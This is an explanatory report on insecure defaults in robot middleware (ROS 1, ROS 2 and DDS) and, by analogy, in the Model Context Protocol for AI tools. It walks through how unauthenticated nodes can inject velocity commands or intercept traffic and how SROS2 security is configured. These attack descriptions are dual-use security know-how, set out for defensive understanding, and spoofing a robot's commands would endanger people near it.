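# Insecure defaults in shared open-source infrastructure: from ROS and DDS to agent tool protocols

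## Robot middleware, agent tool protocols and the role of defaults

Middleware is software that carries messages between the programs of a larger system. The best-known example in robotics is the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework that laboratories and companies have used since the late 2000s to build robot software from many small programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, plays a similar role in AI. AI applications use it to find and call outside tools, such as a company database or the files on a laptop. The first versions of both ROS and MCP had no built-in check on who was connecting. Later versions added an optional one.

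A small group of maintainers writes this software, and very many people build on it, most without ever looking at its settings. A default that suited a research laboratory can therefore end up in a warehouse robot without the owner knowing.

### A camera, a navigation program and a topic

On a wheeled robot with a camera, one program might operate the camera while a navigation program plans the route and uses the images to spot obstacles. In ROS, the camera program publishes its images on a topic, which is a name that both programs use. *Intro to ROS*, a tutorial from the robot manufacturer Clearpath Robotics, uses the name `/image_data` in its camera example. The navigation program subscribes to that name and then receives each new image, as does every other subscriber. If the camera program were connected directly to the navigation program instead, programmers would have to change it each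 time another program needed the images.

The ROS 2 documentation page *Topics* describes this style of messaging as "anonymous". A subscriber ordinarily handles a message without checking which publisher sent it, though a programmer can look that up. Engineers can therefore swap programs in and out without changing the rest of the robot. ROS 2's recording tool depends on this design. It subscribes to whatever topic the user names without disrupting the other programs, which makes it convenient for debugging.

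An intruder's program on the same network can join without permission, just as a recorder can. By publishing on `/image_data`, it could send the navigation program pictures of an empty corridor while a person stands in front of the robot. Nothing in the topic mechanism prevents this, so any protection has to come from elsewhere in the middleware or from the network around it.

### ROS 1, ROS 2 and DDS

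ROS sits above the ordinary operating systems of several linked computers and is not itself an operating system in the usual sense. Quigley, Gerkey and colleagues (2009), who introduced it in *ROS*, called it "a structured communications layer". They worked at Stanford, the University of Southern California and Willow Garage, a robotics incubator in California. A nonprofit now called Open Robotics later took over maintenance.

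The first generation, ROS 1, used network protocols that its own developers had written. It was built for research, which shaped its priorities. Macenski, Foote and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Robot Operating System 2* that in ROS 1 "security, network topology, and system up-time were not prioritized" and that it had no built-in security mechanisms. Two of them, Brian Gerkey and Tully Foote, also co-wrote the 2009 paper, so this is the designers' own account and there is little reason to doubt it.

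The Data Distribution Service (DDS) is a standard for publish-subscribe messaging from the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body. OMG's *Data Distribution Service* (2004) was its first formal version. Several companies already sold similar middleware, and their shared customers wanted the products to work together. *ROS on DDS* (Woodall, 2014) lists battleships, dams, financial systems and spacecraft among the places that used DDS. Various vendors implement the specification, some commercially and some as open source.

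ROS 2 joined these two lines of development. William Woodall, a ROS developer, argued in 2014 for building the next generation of ROS on DDS. He said the project would have much less code to maintain, outsiders could review a written specification, and programs could find each other without the central server that ROS 1 needed. The main drawbacks he acknowledged were the complexity of DDS and a community of vendors and government users that had little in common with ROS's own. The first ROS 2 release came out in December 2017. Programmers still work with topics, much as they did in ROS 1, while DDS carries the messages. DDS is the default, but the ROS 2 documentation also describes an adapter for another protocol, Zenoh.

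Macenski and colleagues list the "builtin security standard" of DDS among the features that led the ROS 2 project to choose it. That standard, DDS-Security, is an extension that adds authentication, access control and encryption. According to the version history in OMG's *DDS Security* (2024), its first formal edition appeared in August 2016, more than eleven years after DDS itself. However, the ROS 2 developers shipped the system with these protections turned off by default.

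### AI agents and the Model Context Protocol

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it affect anything else, an application gives the model a list of tools, with a name, a description and the expected inputs for each. A tool call is model output that picks one of these tools and fills in the inputs. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, the model calls a tool named `weather_current` with the location San Francisco. The application intercepts the call, passes it to the program that offers the tool, and adds the answer to the conversation for the model to use. An AI agent is an application that repeats this cycle, with the model choosing each action as it works on a task. A request to delete a file or query a customer database uses the same format as a harmless weather lookup.

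Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connector for each combination of application and data source. That was the problem that Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) proposed to solve. MCP divides the work among three roles:

- The **host** is the AI application that a person uses, for example the code editor Visual Studio Code.
- An **MCP client** is a component inside the host that holds the connection to one server. The host creates a new client for each server.
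- An **MCP server** is the program that offers the tools.

The word "server" can mislead here because it refers to a role, not a location. In the documentation's example, the editor connects to two servers. One belongs to Sentry, an error-tracking service, and runs on Sentry's machines. The other gives access to local files and runs on the user's own computer.

Those two servers also illustrate the protocol's two standard transports, or ways of carrying messages. With the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the basic text channels that an operating system gives every program. The server needs no network address, so a stranger on the Internet has nothing to connect to. With the Streamable HTTP transport, the server runs as a web service, and the client sends each message as a web request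 to a single address. Such a server typically handles many clients, and its operator has to decide which to admit. The documentation recommends OAuth for this, a web standard that lets a user give one program limited access to their account on another, using tokens.

MCP began on the local side of that divide. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, published on launch day, the programmer Willison (2024) described a first working version in which Anthropic's desktop app started the servers itself and communicated with them over standard input and output. Toolkits for remote servers had been promised but not yet released. A March 2025 revision, reproduced in the software project *Model Context Protocol in OCaml*, added rules for authorization but made them optional. In this respect MCP resembles ROS fairly closely, since both began in settings where checking the caller seemed like needless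 work, and people then used them elsewhere.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, lists as its first design principle that "Servers should be extremely easy to build". The host handles the complicated parts, including security policy and user consent. This is a sensible way to get thousands of people to write servers. However, while a careful host can protect its user from a bad server, it cannot protect a server when a stranger connects with a different client.

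Many people did write servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's software development kits, four times the level at the start of the year, and more than 950 servers in the company's directory. Download figures are a poor guide to the number of users because they include many automated reinstallations, but they do show how much software now depends on the choices in those kits. Anthropic donated the protocol in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

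### Authentication, authorization and encryption

Securing a connection involves at least three separate protections. Authentication is checking who is connecting. Authorization is deciding what a connected party may do. Encryption scrambles messages so that only holders of the right key can read them.

OMG's *DDS Security* (2016) explains the threats to DDS using characters on one network, and they fit the robot's camera topic with slight changes. Alice is the camera program, which has permission to publish images, and Bob is the navigation program, which has permission to read them.

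Suppose Alice and Bob have proved their identities and the rules let only Alice publish, but nobody has turned on encryption. Eve is connected to the same network. She has no permission to read the topic, but she can copy the images because they cross the network in readable form. The robot still drives normally, so its owner has no sign that an outsider is viewing images of the building.

If encryption is on but authentication is off, the rule that only Alice may publish still applies, but Bob cannot check whether a sender is Alice. Trudy, an intruder, can connect under Alice's name, agree an encryption key with Bob and send him false pictures. The encryption works as designed, but it only prevents others from reading the pictures Trudy sends.

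Authorization can also be missing. Mallory is a legitimate logging program with a valid certificate, and she needs to read the images. If no rule separates readers from publishers, she can also publish images under her real name and over an encrypted connection, and the robot will steer by them. OMG's original version of Mallory is more troublesome because, although the rules forbid her to publish, as a reader she holds the same secret key that Alice uses to mark messages as genuine, so she can forge Alice's mark. Alice can prevent this by using a different key for each recipient. She can also use digital signatures, but OMG estimates that the ordinary keyed check runs about 1,000 times faster, which matters on a robot that sends many messages a second.

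The same distinctions apply to MCP. A remote server with an `https` address encrypts its traffic but may still answer anyone who finds the address. A server that checks identities can still give a user's agent a token that permits deletion when the task only requires reading.

### Defaults, and the people downstream of them

A default is the setting that applies when the person installing the software changes nothing. Opt-in security is protection that exists in the software but stays off until someone turns it on. ROS 2 is a clear example. According to its documentation, the security features remain off "even when the proper security files are present" until the user sets the environment variable `ROS_SECURITY_ENABLE` to true. With OpenDDS, an open-source implementation of DDS, the choice comes earlier, when the software is compiled. OpenDDS's *DDS Security* warns that the standard build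 leaves security out, so a developer who wants it has to compile with that option.

Upstream means the shared project, such as ROS 2 or an MCP development kit. Downstream means those who build products on it or deploy them, such as a robot's manufacturer and the hospital that runs the robot. Upstream and downstream have few obligations to each other. ROS 2 is licensed under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the code without having to contribute anything back. A manufacturer can therefore ship ROS 2 in a product without telling the maintainers, who may not know which deployments a change would break.

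Retrofitting protection means adding it or switching it on after others already depend on the software. The main difficulty is that this can break their systems. Under the DDS-Security specification, programs with the security extension can exchange messages with older programs only if the operator configures the system to admit unauthorized participants, and even then only on unprotected topics. If an operator protects only half the programs in a factory, the two halves may no longer be able to communicate. ROS 1 had a retrofit called SROS, which Macenski and colleagues judged successful but difficult to maintain.

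If the maintainers of shared software change an open default to a secure one, that single decision reaches everyone who upgrades, but the maintainers get the complaints from everyone whose system stops working. If they leave the default alone, each manufacturer and user has to find the setting, understand it and secure their own system, and many will not know the setting exists. Changing the default early disrupts fewer systems, since fewer depend on the old behaviour, but there is also less evidence of harm to justify the change. An open default can still be reasonable. A student with one robot on a private network gains little from managing certificates, and software that is tedious to start with may never attract any users to protect.

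### Timeline

- **December 2004:** OMG publishes DDS 1.0.
- **November 2007:** The first ROS code appears in a public repository.
- **January 2010:** Willow Garage releases ROS 1.0.
- **June 2014:** Woodall makes the case for building the next generation of ROS on DDS.
- **August 2016:** OMG publishes DDS-Security 1.0.
- **December 2017:** The first ROS 2 distribution comes out.
- **November 2024:** Anthropic releases MCP, with support for local servers in its desktop app.
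- **March 2025:** A revision of MCP introduces authorization as an optional feature.
- **December 2025:** Anthropic donates MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation.
- **July 2026:** The fifth version of the MCP specification tightens the authorization rules.

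## How ROS 1 and DDS came to trust every program on the network

In ROS, a node is a running program, and two nodes have to find each other before they can exchange messages. ROS 1 solves this with the master, a program that records which nodes publish and read each topic.

### How two ROS 1 nodes connect

Suppose a wheeled robot has a base node, which drives the motors, and a planner node, which chooses the route. The planner publishes speeds on a topic that ROS users usually name `/cmd_vel`, and the base subscribes to it. The technical overview on the ROS Wiki, the project's documentation site, gives the order of events, and the wiki's *Master API* and *Slave API* list what each call contains. The first four steps use XML-RPC, which lets one program call a function in another by sending a short XML text as a web request.

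1. The base contacts the master, normally on TCP port 11311, and registers as a subscriber. It sends its own name, the topic, the message type and an address where other nodes can reach it. The master replies with the addresses of current publishers, of which there are none yet. The call has no field for a password, key or certificate, so the master simply accepts the name.
2. The planner registers as a publisher with the same four items. Again the master accepts the name, and it has no list of which nodes may publish speeds.
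3. The master calls the base with the new list of publishers. Nothing in this call proves that it came from the master, and the base accepts it from any program that can reach it.
4. The base contacts the planner directly and requests the topic. The planner answers with a port number, as it would for any other caller.
5. The base opens a connection to that port. The two nodes exchange a header that includes the topic name and a checksum of the message type, and the planner starts sending. The checksum confirms that both nodes use the same message format, but it proves nothing about who they are.

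From then on, the planner sends messages directly to the base, not through the master. According to *SROS* (White, Christensen and Quigley, 2016), the messages travel in clear text, and the receiver cannot check whether they were altered on the way.

The checksum does sometimes hinder an intruder. In *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018) describe a test on Herb2, a University of Washington robot, with its operators' consent. They found a function for moving the robot's neck, but they could not produce a matching checksum because the laboratory had never published the request format. Once the laboratory sent them the file defining that format, they moved the neck. Speed commands normally use a standard format that anyone can download with ROS, so the checksum rarely blocks them.

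An intruder can also use these calls to shut down a node, since the shutdown call requires only a caller's name. *CryptoROS* (Amini, Sulaiman and Kurais, 2018) points out that an intruder can instead replace a node by starting a new one under the same name. It also describes an attack on step 3, in which the attacker sends the subscriber a false list of publishers containing the attacker's own address, then reads or alters every message before passing it on. When White and Quigley presented a security add-on for ROS 1 at ROSCon, the ROS developers' conference, in 2016, they still listed checking a caller's identity before answering these calls as future work.

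### A velocity command from an uninvited node

Suppose a visitor's laptop is on the robot's wireless network. The visitor starts a node named `/planner2` and registers it as a publisher on `/cmd_vel`. ROS allows several publishers on one topic, so the registration succeeds. The master sends the robot's base the updated list of publishers, and the base automatically connects to the new address. The laptop then sends a command to drive forward at half a metre per second.

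The message is six numbers, three for movement and three for rotation, with no field for a sender. Each time a message arrives, the base's driver sets the motors to match, so a command from the laptop has the same effect as one from the planner. A driver could be written to look up the name the sender declared when it connected, but the visitor chose that name and could have chosen a more convincing one.

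Meanwhile the planner keeps publishing. If a person is standing in front of the robot, the planner might send a speed of zero ten times a second. If the laptop sends its own command ninety times a second, nine out of ten messages reaching the base tell it to drive forward, and each zero is replaced after about a hundredth of a second. A speed limit in the motor controller would not help, because half a metre per second is an ordinary speed. A bumper switch wired directly to the motors would still stop the robot, whoever sent the command.

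DeMarinis and colleagues tried something similar on their own Baxter, a two-armed research robot behind a router that allowed incoming connections only to the master's port. They could not view its camera images, because a subscriber has to open further connections to the robot and the router blocked those. Publishing worked because the robot opens the connection when it receives data. From outside the network, they changed the picture on the robot's face and published joint angles. They could also change the settings of the arm's controller, where wrong values can make the arm swing back and forth unexpectedly. A router that blocks other incoming connections can therefore still leave a robot open to outside commands if the master is reachable.

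### How plain DDS programs find each other

DDS has no master. Each program joins a numbered domain as a participant and, by default, discovers the domain's other participants automatically. It announces its presence by multicast to every machine listening on the local network. The participants then exchange lists of the topics they write and read, with the message type and delivery settings for each. When a writer and a reader match, the writer starts sending data to the reader's address.

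The domain number keeps separate systems, such as two robots in neighbouring rooms, from interfering with each other, but it is not a secret. ROS 2 uses domain 0 unless the user picks another, and the standard port for announcements is 7400 plus 250 times the domain number. Port numbers stop at 65535, which leaves 233 possible domains, so an intruder could try them all quickly.

The visitor's laptop needs even fewer steps in DDS than in ROS 1. It joins the domain and announces that it writes speeds on the base's topic. If the type and delivery settings match, the base accepts the laptop's speeds along with the planner's. Plain DDS does not require either participant to prove its identity. Slides by RTI (2018), a DDS vendor, list unauthorized subscription and unauthorized publication first among the threats to DDS.

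Default discovery in DDS mostly stays within the local network because ordinary Internet routers do not forward multicast announcements, whereas a ROS 1 master answers anyone who can reach its port. But the master is an obvious place to put a firewall rule or an identity check, and DDS has no equivalent. Woodall noted that several vendors offer static discovery, where the developer lists the participants in advance. This reduces accidental connections, but an intruder who copies a listed participant's details can still connect.

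### The designers' reasons

According to DeMarinis and colleagues, the designers of ROS made a "conscious decision to exclude security mechanisms" because they had no clear model of the threats and were not security experts. Stefanie Tellex, a co-author of the paper, told Brown University (2018) that the designers "explicitly left security to the end users". Both accounts are second-hand and date from about a decade after work on ROS began, and the paper cites no document for its claim about the decision. In their own writing, the designers put more emphasis on what researchers wanted from the software.

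Quigley and colleagues named five goals for ROS in 2009: peer-to-peer, tools-based, multi-lingual, thin, and free and open-source. They did not list security. They described the ease of adding and removing nodes while a robot runs as "one of its most powerful and fundamental features". In their example, a researcher working on grasping may need a dozen other nodes running before an experiment can start, but can leave those running and restart only the node under development. An identity check would have added work at this step, since every new node would need credentials before it could connect.

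The goal of supporting several languages probably made security harder to add, too. The team wrote ROS separately for each programming language, and by 2009 it supported C++, Python, Octave and LISP. They chose XML-RPC partly because most major languages already had a reasonable implementation of it. An encrypted and authenticated connection would have needed the same support in all four. The 2016 security add-on later ran into this problem. Amini and colleagues found that it worked only with the Python version of ROS.

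Gerkey (2014) gave the fullest account of the original assumptions in *Why ROS 2?*. ROS began as the development environment for the PR2, a research robot from Willow Garage. Its designers assumed a single robot with powerful onboard computers and an excellent network connection, used mostly by academics. They also wanted maximum flexibility, "with nothing prescribed or proscribed". In 2016, White, Christensen and Quigley wrote that the values of robotics researchers had "biased" the original development, which is close to an admission because Quigley was the lead author of the 2009 paper. Fazzari (2019) wrote more bluntly in *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* that ROS 1 put flexibility above everything else "at the cost of security".

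Every PR2 shipped with a virtual private network (VPN), which lets approved remote machines join a private network over an encrypted link. This detail, reported by DeMarinis and colleagues, supports the idea that the open default was a deliberate choice. Somebody had evidently thought about outsiders and decided to keep them off the network instead of checking them inside ROS. This was sound for the PR2, but anyone could download ROS for a different robot, and the download came with the open default and no VPN.

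DDS had different origins from ROS 1. OMG adopted it in June 2003 after a joint submission from RTI, Thales, MITRE and OIS. In 2004, Gerardo Pardo-Castellote of RTI described its goal as "the efficient distribution of data in a distributed system". His examples of publish-subscribe messaging in use were US Navy systems, including the LPD 17 amphibious ships and the DD(X) destroyer programme. Woodall's list of DDS users also includes flight systems and train switchboards.

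The most likely explanation for the missing identity checks is that such operators already controlled who could reach the network. On a warship, for example, guards and locked doors make it hard for a stranger to connect a laptop. Woodall cited these deployments as evidence that DDS was reliable and flexible. They do support that claim, but they are much weaker evidence that DDS would be safe on a university's wireless network, which lacks the same physical protection.

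Security also seems to have played a smaller part in the move to DDS than later accounts imply. Gerkey's 2014 article lists six new uses for ROS 2, including teams of robots, real-time control and unreliable networks, but security is not among them. Woodall, writing the same month, mentioned "security over SSL" in passing, as one of several specifications that OMG had recently added or was adding to DDS. By 2022, Macenski and colleagues described security as essential to moving the industry forward. Their view may well have changed as robots reached customers, but in the earlier documents, the project's main aim was reliable messaging with less code to maintain.

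### Rosbridge and the robot at DEF CON

Ordinary ROS 1 connections are awkward to use over the Internet because nodes connect to each other on many different ports. Rosbridge, a gateway between ROS and the web, needs only one. It accepts WebSocket connections, which a web page can open and keep open, and uses them to pass requests to ROS and data back. Web developers can then build pages that show a robot's camera images or drive the robot, and visitors don't need to install ROS.

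Rosbridge could encrypt connections, limit the topics that web clients could use, and require an authorization code before accepting a request. DeMarinis and colleagues found that all of these protections were "optional and disabled by default", so anyone could connect through a rosbridge installation that still had its default settings. To use authorization codes, the operator also had to set up a separate server to issue them.

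This default is harder to excuse than the master's. The designers of ROS 1 could say they never meant the master to be open to the public, but rosbridge existed partly to give the public access to robots, and the ROS Wiki's security page recommends looking into it for that purpose. The page is right that rosbridge can be safer than an exposed master, since an operator can hide the dangerous topics. But the operator has to know which topics are dangerous and change the settings.

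The underlying problem was demonstrated publicly in 2012 at DEF CON 20, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where researchers invited attendees to break into a robot. The robot was a honeypot, a system set up to attract attacks so that its owners can study them. Amini and colleagues describe it as car-like, with two cameras, a compass and a small computer running Linux and ROS. Attendees could drive it through a web page, but one who knew ROS bypassed the page and drove it by publishing messages to it directly. According to DeMarinis and colleagues, the researchers also reported plain-text communication, unprotected ports and unencrypted stored data.

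This is limited evidence of danger to working robots, since the robot was a deliberate target at a conference full of people who enjoy such challenges. But the attack took little skill. The attendee used ROS in the normal way, and any graduate student who had worked through the tutorials could have done the same. A login on the web page would not have been enough protection, because the page was only one of several ways to reach the motors. The warning came two years before Gerkey and Woodall set out their plans for ROS 2, and four years before White and Quigley presented their add-on.

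### Did isolated laboratories justify the default?

An open default suited a group with one robot on a closed network, since everyone who could send the robot a command was probably in the same room, and most of them were allowed to reprogram it. The ROS Wiki still recommends using a network with no Internet connection or a firewall that blocks port 11311, and it suggests a VPN for remote users.

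The weak point is the assumption that the network is isolated. The typical robot in the 2009 paper already had a wireless link to more powerful computers elsewhere, so its traffic was not confined to cables inside the robot. The ROS Wiki describes two other ways isolation can fail by accident. Some universities give every campus computer a public Internet address, which makes a master reachable from anywhere unless someone adds a firewall. A researcher may also start a master on a laptop in the laboratory, leave it running, and then join an open campus network.

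DeMarinis and colleagues found their own Baxter robot this way. They had opened port 11311 on the router to work with the robot remotely and forgot to close it when the project ended, so the robot stayed reachable for several months. They made this mistake even though they knew the software well enough to scan the whole Internet for it. More than 70% of the exposed masters they found were on university or research networks, so the assumption of a closed network failed in the places it was meant to describe. With an open default, users have to keep a network closed for years, through changes of staff and projects, and a single forgotten router setting can expose it.

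By June 2014 at the latest, the assumption that every program on the network could be trusted no longer held outside research. Gerkey wrote that month that ROS-based manufacturing, agricultural and commercial cleaning robots were coming to market, and that NASA expected to run ROS on a robot aboard the International Space Station. A cleaning robot works on its customer's network, which its designers will never see. Macenski and colleagues recalled that many companies were building workarounds on top of ROS 1 to make their products reliable. In 2016 White and colleagues wrote that network security and identity checks had become some of the most requested features. The security company IOActive (2017) reported that research robots commonly became commercial products with no added protection.

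By then, so many people relied on ROS 1 that Gerkey considered major changes too risky. Much of the existing ROS code still worked with versions going back to February 2009, and he wanted ROS 1 to "keep working and be unaffected by the development of ROS 2". The developers therefore built ROS 2 as a separate set of packages, and existing ROS 1 robots kept a master that accepted every caller.

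## How security was added to ROS 2 and what switching it on takes

SROS, the 2016 security add-on for ROS 1, secured every connection between nodes with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that also protects web pages. Each node carried a certificate, a small file that ties a name to a cryptographic key. The robot's owner ran a certificate authority (CA) by keeping one secret key and using it to sign every node's certificate. A visitor's laptop without a signed certificate could no longer connect.

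White and colleagues also put each node's permissions into its certificate. If an intruder took over the camera node and edited its certificate to let it publish speeds, the owner's signature would no longer match and the other nodes would refuse the connection. The designers thought writing a complete list of permissions by hand looked "daunting", so they added tools that drafted the list by recording what a running robot did. SROS also used AppArmor, a Linux security feature, to limit which files and devices a node could reach on its own computer.

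This design suited a retrofit because the changes were in the ROS library and existing programs could use them unmodified. But SROS never got far beyond a prototype. White (2016), in *Announcing SROS! Security enhancements for ROS*, warned that it "must not be considered production-grade", and the project's website still carried that warning in 2018, according to *Scanning the Internet for ROS*. SROS also worked only with Python nodes, so it could not protect a motor driver written in C++. In *Robotics security*, a 2019 article from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, Fazzari described SROS as "essentially a fork", meaning a separate copy of ROS that someone has to update whenever the original changes. Nobody kept the copy up to date, and Goerke, Timmermann and Baumgart, in *Who Controls Your Robot?*, dated the last relevant change to its code to August 2016, about two months before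 White announced the project.

Other attempts to secure ROS 1 fared little better. SRI Secure ROS, which sent all traffic between computers through an encrypted tunnel, had no significant changes after April 2017. Goerke and colleagues counted nine protection mechanisms for ROS 1, four of which had little or no published code. They advised most ROS 1 users to set up a VPN and move to ROS 2 once it met their needs. Timing probably hurt SROS most, since the first ROS 2 distribution came out only fourteen months after White's announcement. In *SROS2*, Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022) wrote that the community's security work had moved to ROS 2 and that nobody was actively maintaining the early ROS 1 efforts.

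### What DDS-Security checks

OMG had published DDS-Security 1.0 in August 2016, so the ROS 2 developers could use a finished standard instead of writing their own protection. Version 1.1 followed in 2018 and another edition in 2024. The standard divides security tasks among plugins, replaceable modules with fixed jobs, and ROS 2 uses three of them.

The authentication plugin checks identities when two participants discover each other. Each participant has a private key and a certificate signed by the CA, and must answer a challenge that only the holder of the right private key can answer. The two then agree on a shared secret without revealing it to anyone listening in.

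The access control plugin controls what an authenticated participant may do. It reads two documents, each signed by a CA. The governance file sets rules for the whole domain, such as whether to admit participants without certificates and which traffic to encrypt. Each participant also has its own permissions file, which lists the topics that participant may read and write. This file contains the same name as the participant's certificate, so the camera program cannot simply present the planner's permissions.

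The cryptographic plugin encrypts messages with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also attaches a check value to each message so the receiver can detect any change made in transit.

DDS-Security defines two more plugins, for logging security events and for labelling data. Fazzari explained that ROS 2 uses neither because the standard doesn't require vendors to include them, and some vendors leave them out. According to notes from *ROS2 Security Working Group Online Meeting* (2019), developers discussed adding the logging plugin. They hoped to use its records of refused connections to correct mistakes in the permissions.

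### Securing a talker and a listener

SROS2 is the set of ROS 2 features and tools that use DDS-Security. Despite its separate name, it is part of ordinary ROS 2. Its basic unit is the enclave, a set of keys and permissions for one process or a group of processes.

ROS 2's *Setting up security*, a tutorial that its writers rate as advanced and expect to take 15 minutes, uses two small programs. A talker publishes text on a topic named `chatter` and a listener prints it. To secure them, the user works through these steps:

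1. Make a folder and run `ros2 security create_keystore` in it. The keystore is the directory for all the security files. The command generates the CA's private key and certificate, then writes and signs a governance file. In the version that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues printed, this file shuts out participants without certificates and encrypts the data on every topic.
2. Run `ros2 security create_enclave` twice, once for each program. Each run creates a private key, a certificate and a signed permissions file.
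3. Set three environment variables in the talker's terminal and again in the listener's. `ROS_SECURITY_KEYSTORE` gives the location of the keystore, `ROS_SECURITY_ENABLE` turns security on, and `ROS_SECURITY_STRATEGY` selects strict enforcement.
4. Start each program with an extra argument that names its enclave.

That makes thirteen commands, including the one for entering the new folder, compared with two for the unsecured demonstration. A user who puts the variables in a start-up file needs three fewer.

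At this point, the two programs authenticate each other and encrypt their messages. A second ROS 2 tutorial, *Setting access controls*, covers how to restrict the talker to its own topic. The user opens the talker's permissions file and lists the allowed topics under their DDS names (`chatter` becomes `rt/chatter`). The list must also include several topics that ROS 2 uses internally for settings and discovery. The user then signs the file again with the CA's private key. If anyone edits it afterwards, even by adding a blank line, the signature becomes invalid and the program won't start under strict enforcement.

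Debugging also takes more effort. Any ROS 2 user can normally run `ros2 topic list` to see what a robot is publishing. On a secured robot, that command needs an enclave, either its own or another program's, and the tutorial uses the listener's. The tutorial also advises against using the background program that normally speeds up such commands, because that program may not have an enclave.

### Strict and permissive enforcement

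Fazzari wrote in a design article, last revised in July 2020, that by default "none of the security features of DDS are enabled". The documentation for the current release describes the same default, and the release notes for Lyrical Luth, the May 2026 release of ROS 2, do not list a change to it among the new features. Anyone who compiles Fast DDS, the default DDS implementation, from source also has to add a build option to include the security plugins.

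Even when security is on, enforcement is permissive by default, so a program that cannot find its security files starts without protection. Strict enforcement stops such a program from starting.

The tutorial shows the difference between permissive and strict mode with a deliberately misconfigured listener. While the secured talker is running, the user starts the listener with security on but no path to the keystore. In permissive mode, the listener starts but receives nothing, because it cannot decrypt the talker's messages. In strict mode, it fails with an error, which is easier to diagnose.

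A robot would be in more danger if every program on it had the same wrong path. In permissive mode, all the programs would start unprotected and exchange messages as usual. The robot would work, so its owner could easily believe that security was on. A typing mistake can have the same result because both settings are case-sensitive. Typing `True` instead of `true` leaves security off, and typing `enforce` instead of `Enforce` leaves the robot in permissive mode.

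Permissive mode is useful during development, when engineers often start programs that have no credentials yet. It is hard to justify on a finished product, and the manufacturer has to remember to change it.

### From two nodes to fifty processes

ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore* describes the files the tools create, which is enough to estimate how many a larger robot would need. The keystore has four shared files: the CA's key, its certificate, and two versions of the governance file, one readable and one signed. Each enclave adds four files and three links to shared ones. The shared folders contain four more links. The totals below assume one enclave per process.

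| | Two nodes | Fifty processes |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that create the keystore and enclaves | 3 | 51 |
| Separate files | 12 | 204 |
| Links to shared files | 10 | 154 |
| Files and links that the processes load | 12 | 300 |
| Private keys, including the CA's | 3 | 51 |
| Pairs of processes that may authenticate each other | 1 | 1,225 |

Most of the typing can be automated. One SROS2 command inspects a running robot and writes a policy for everything it finds, another generates all the keys and permissions files from that policy, and a script could do the rest. The harder work is deciding which of the fifty processes should have access to which topics, and then checking that the robot still does everything it should.

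An engineer can avoid much of this by having all fifty processes share one enclave and its six files. Encryption and authentication would still keep out a stranger on the network. But every process would have the same permissions, so an intruder who took over the camera program could publish speeds to the motors. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggested a compromise for Navigation2, a widely used collection of route-planning programs. Its closely connected planning programs would share one enclave, while cameras and motor control would be kept in others. They admitted that choosing such boundaries "remains rather ambiguous for users".

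Starting the robot can also take extra work. In its guide to the fleet-management software Open-RMF, the Open Source Robotics Foundation (OSRF) wrote that SROS2 did not yet support launch files, which start many nodes together, and recommended starting each program from a script instead. SROS2 may support launch files now, because the ROS 2 design article on enclaves includes examples of them.

### Speed, certificates and vendors

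Published measurements give only a rough idea of how much security slows a robot down. Goerke and colleagues reviewed several performance studies and reported that some protection mechanisms significantly affected processor time or throughput. The experiments usually involved just two nodes, and Goerke and colleagues doubted that the results would apply to working robots. They knew of no study that compared all the mechanisms on larger, realistic systems.

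A two-node test can understate or overstate the overhead of security. It includes only one authentication handshake, while a robot with fifty separate participants may need 1,225 when it starts. A test that sends large messages as fast as possible will exaggerate the overhead for a robot that sends a short speed command ten times a second. Camera images are more likely to cause trouble, because the processor has to encrypt far more data. A manufacturer would have to measure the overhead on its own robot.

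Certificates need attention for as long as the robot is in service. With a CA, each process needs only one trusted delivery of credentials, instead of a separate exchange with every other process. Adding programs or changing permissions requires the CA's private key, so losing it prevents the owner from making these changes, and anyone who steals a copy can make them. The key isn't needed while the robot runs, so the ROS 2 documentation suggests storing it offline, and OSRF advises removing it before the robot is deployed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledged that SROS2 had no special tools for delivering credentials to robots and that updating certificates needed more work.

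Revoking credentials is harder still. According to *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, by Xia, Gao and Shi, an administrator who wants to revoke an enclave can either wait for it to expire or replace the security files on every node and device, which means restarting the nodes. The permissions in the ROS 2 tutorial are valid for ten years, so waiting is too slow if a robot is stolen. Replacing the files could mean stopping a whole warehouse fleet.

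SROS2 normally stores private keys in plain files, which anyone with sufficient access to the robot's computer can copy. eProsima and Unikie's *Announcing REP-2015* proposed keeping them in a hardware security module, a chip or device that performs cryptographic operations without revealing the key. This would stop an intruder from copying a key to another machine, though an intruder who controlled the robot could still use the key through the module. Developers had already discussed the idea at the 2019 working-group meeting. eProsima, which develops Fast DDS, had shipped the feature for a year in Vulcanexus, its own ROS 2 bundle, before asking the wider project to adopt it.

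Manufacturers also have to agree on a DDS vendor. The current tutorial states that secure communication between vendors "is not supported". Fazzari had expected the built-in plugins to make ROS 2's security features "work across vendors with minimal effort", because every compliant vendor has to support them. The same SROS2 tools can prepare files for different vendors' products, but programs that communicate with each other must all use the same vendor's product. If a company buys an arm that runs Fast DDS and a mobile base that runs Cyclone DDS, another open-source implementation, it may have to change the software on one of them to secure the link, which it can avoid by leaving security off.

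### Changing topics and fixed permissions

ROS makes it easy to start a program, rename its topics or add another robot while the system is running, but DDS-Security requires someone to list in advance what each participant will do and sign the list. In the access control tutorial, the talker fails to launch if the user renames its `chatter` topic when starting it.

The SROS2 tool can generate the list automatically, but it records only what is running at that moment, so it can miss a program that calls a service briefly and then disconnects. For example, if a delivery robot sends a request to open a lift only when it reaches one, a policy recorded in the corridor may leave out that request, and the robot would then be unable to open the lift.

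Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried the process on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small research robot, with Navigation2 and a mapping program. They recommended recording a policy, restarting the robot with enforcement on, looking for refused requests and adding the missing permissions, then repeating this until everything worked. They expected refusals to be unavoidable on moderately complex robots. SROS offered much the same method in 2016, and it depends on testing every situation the robot will meet.

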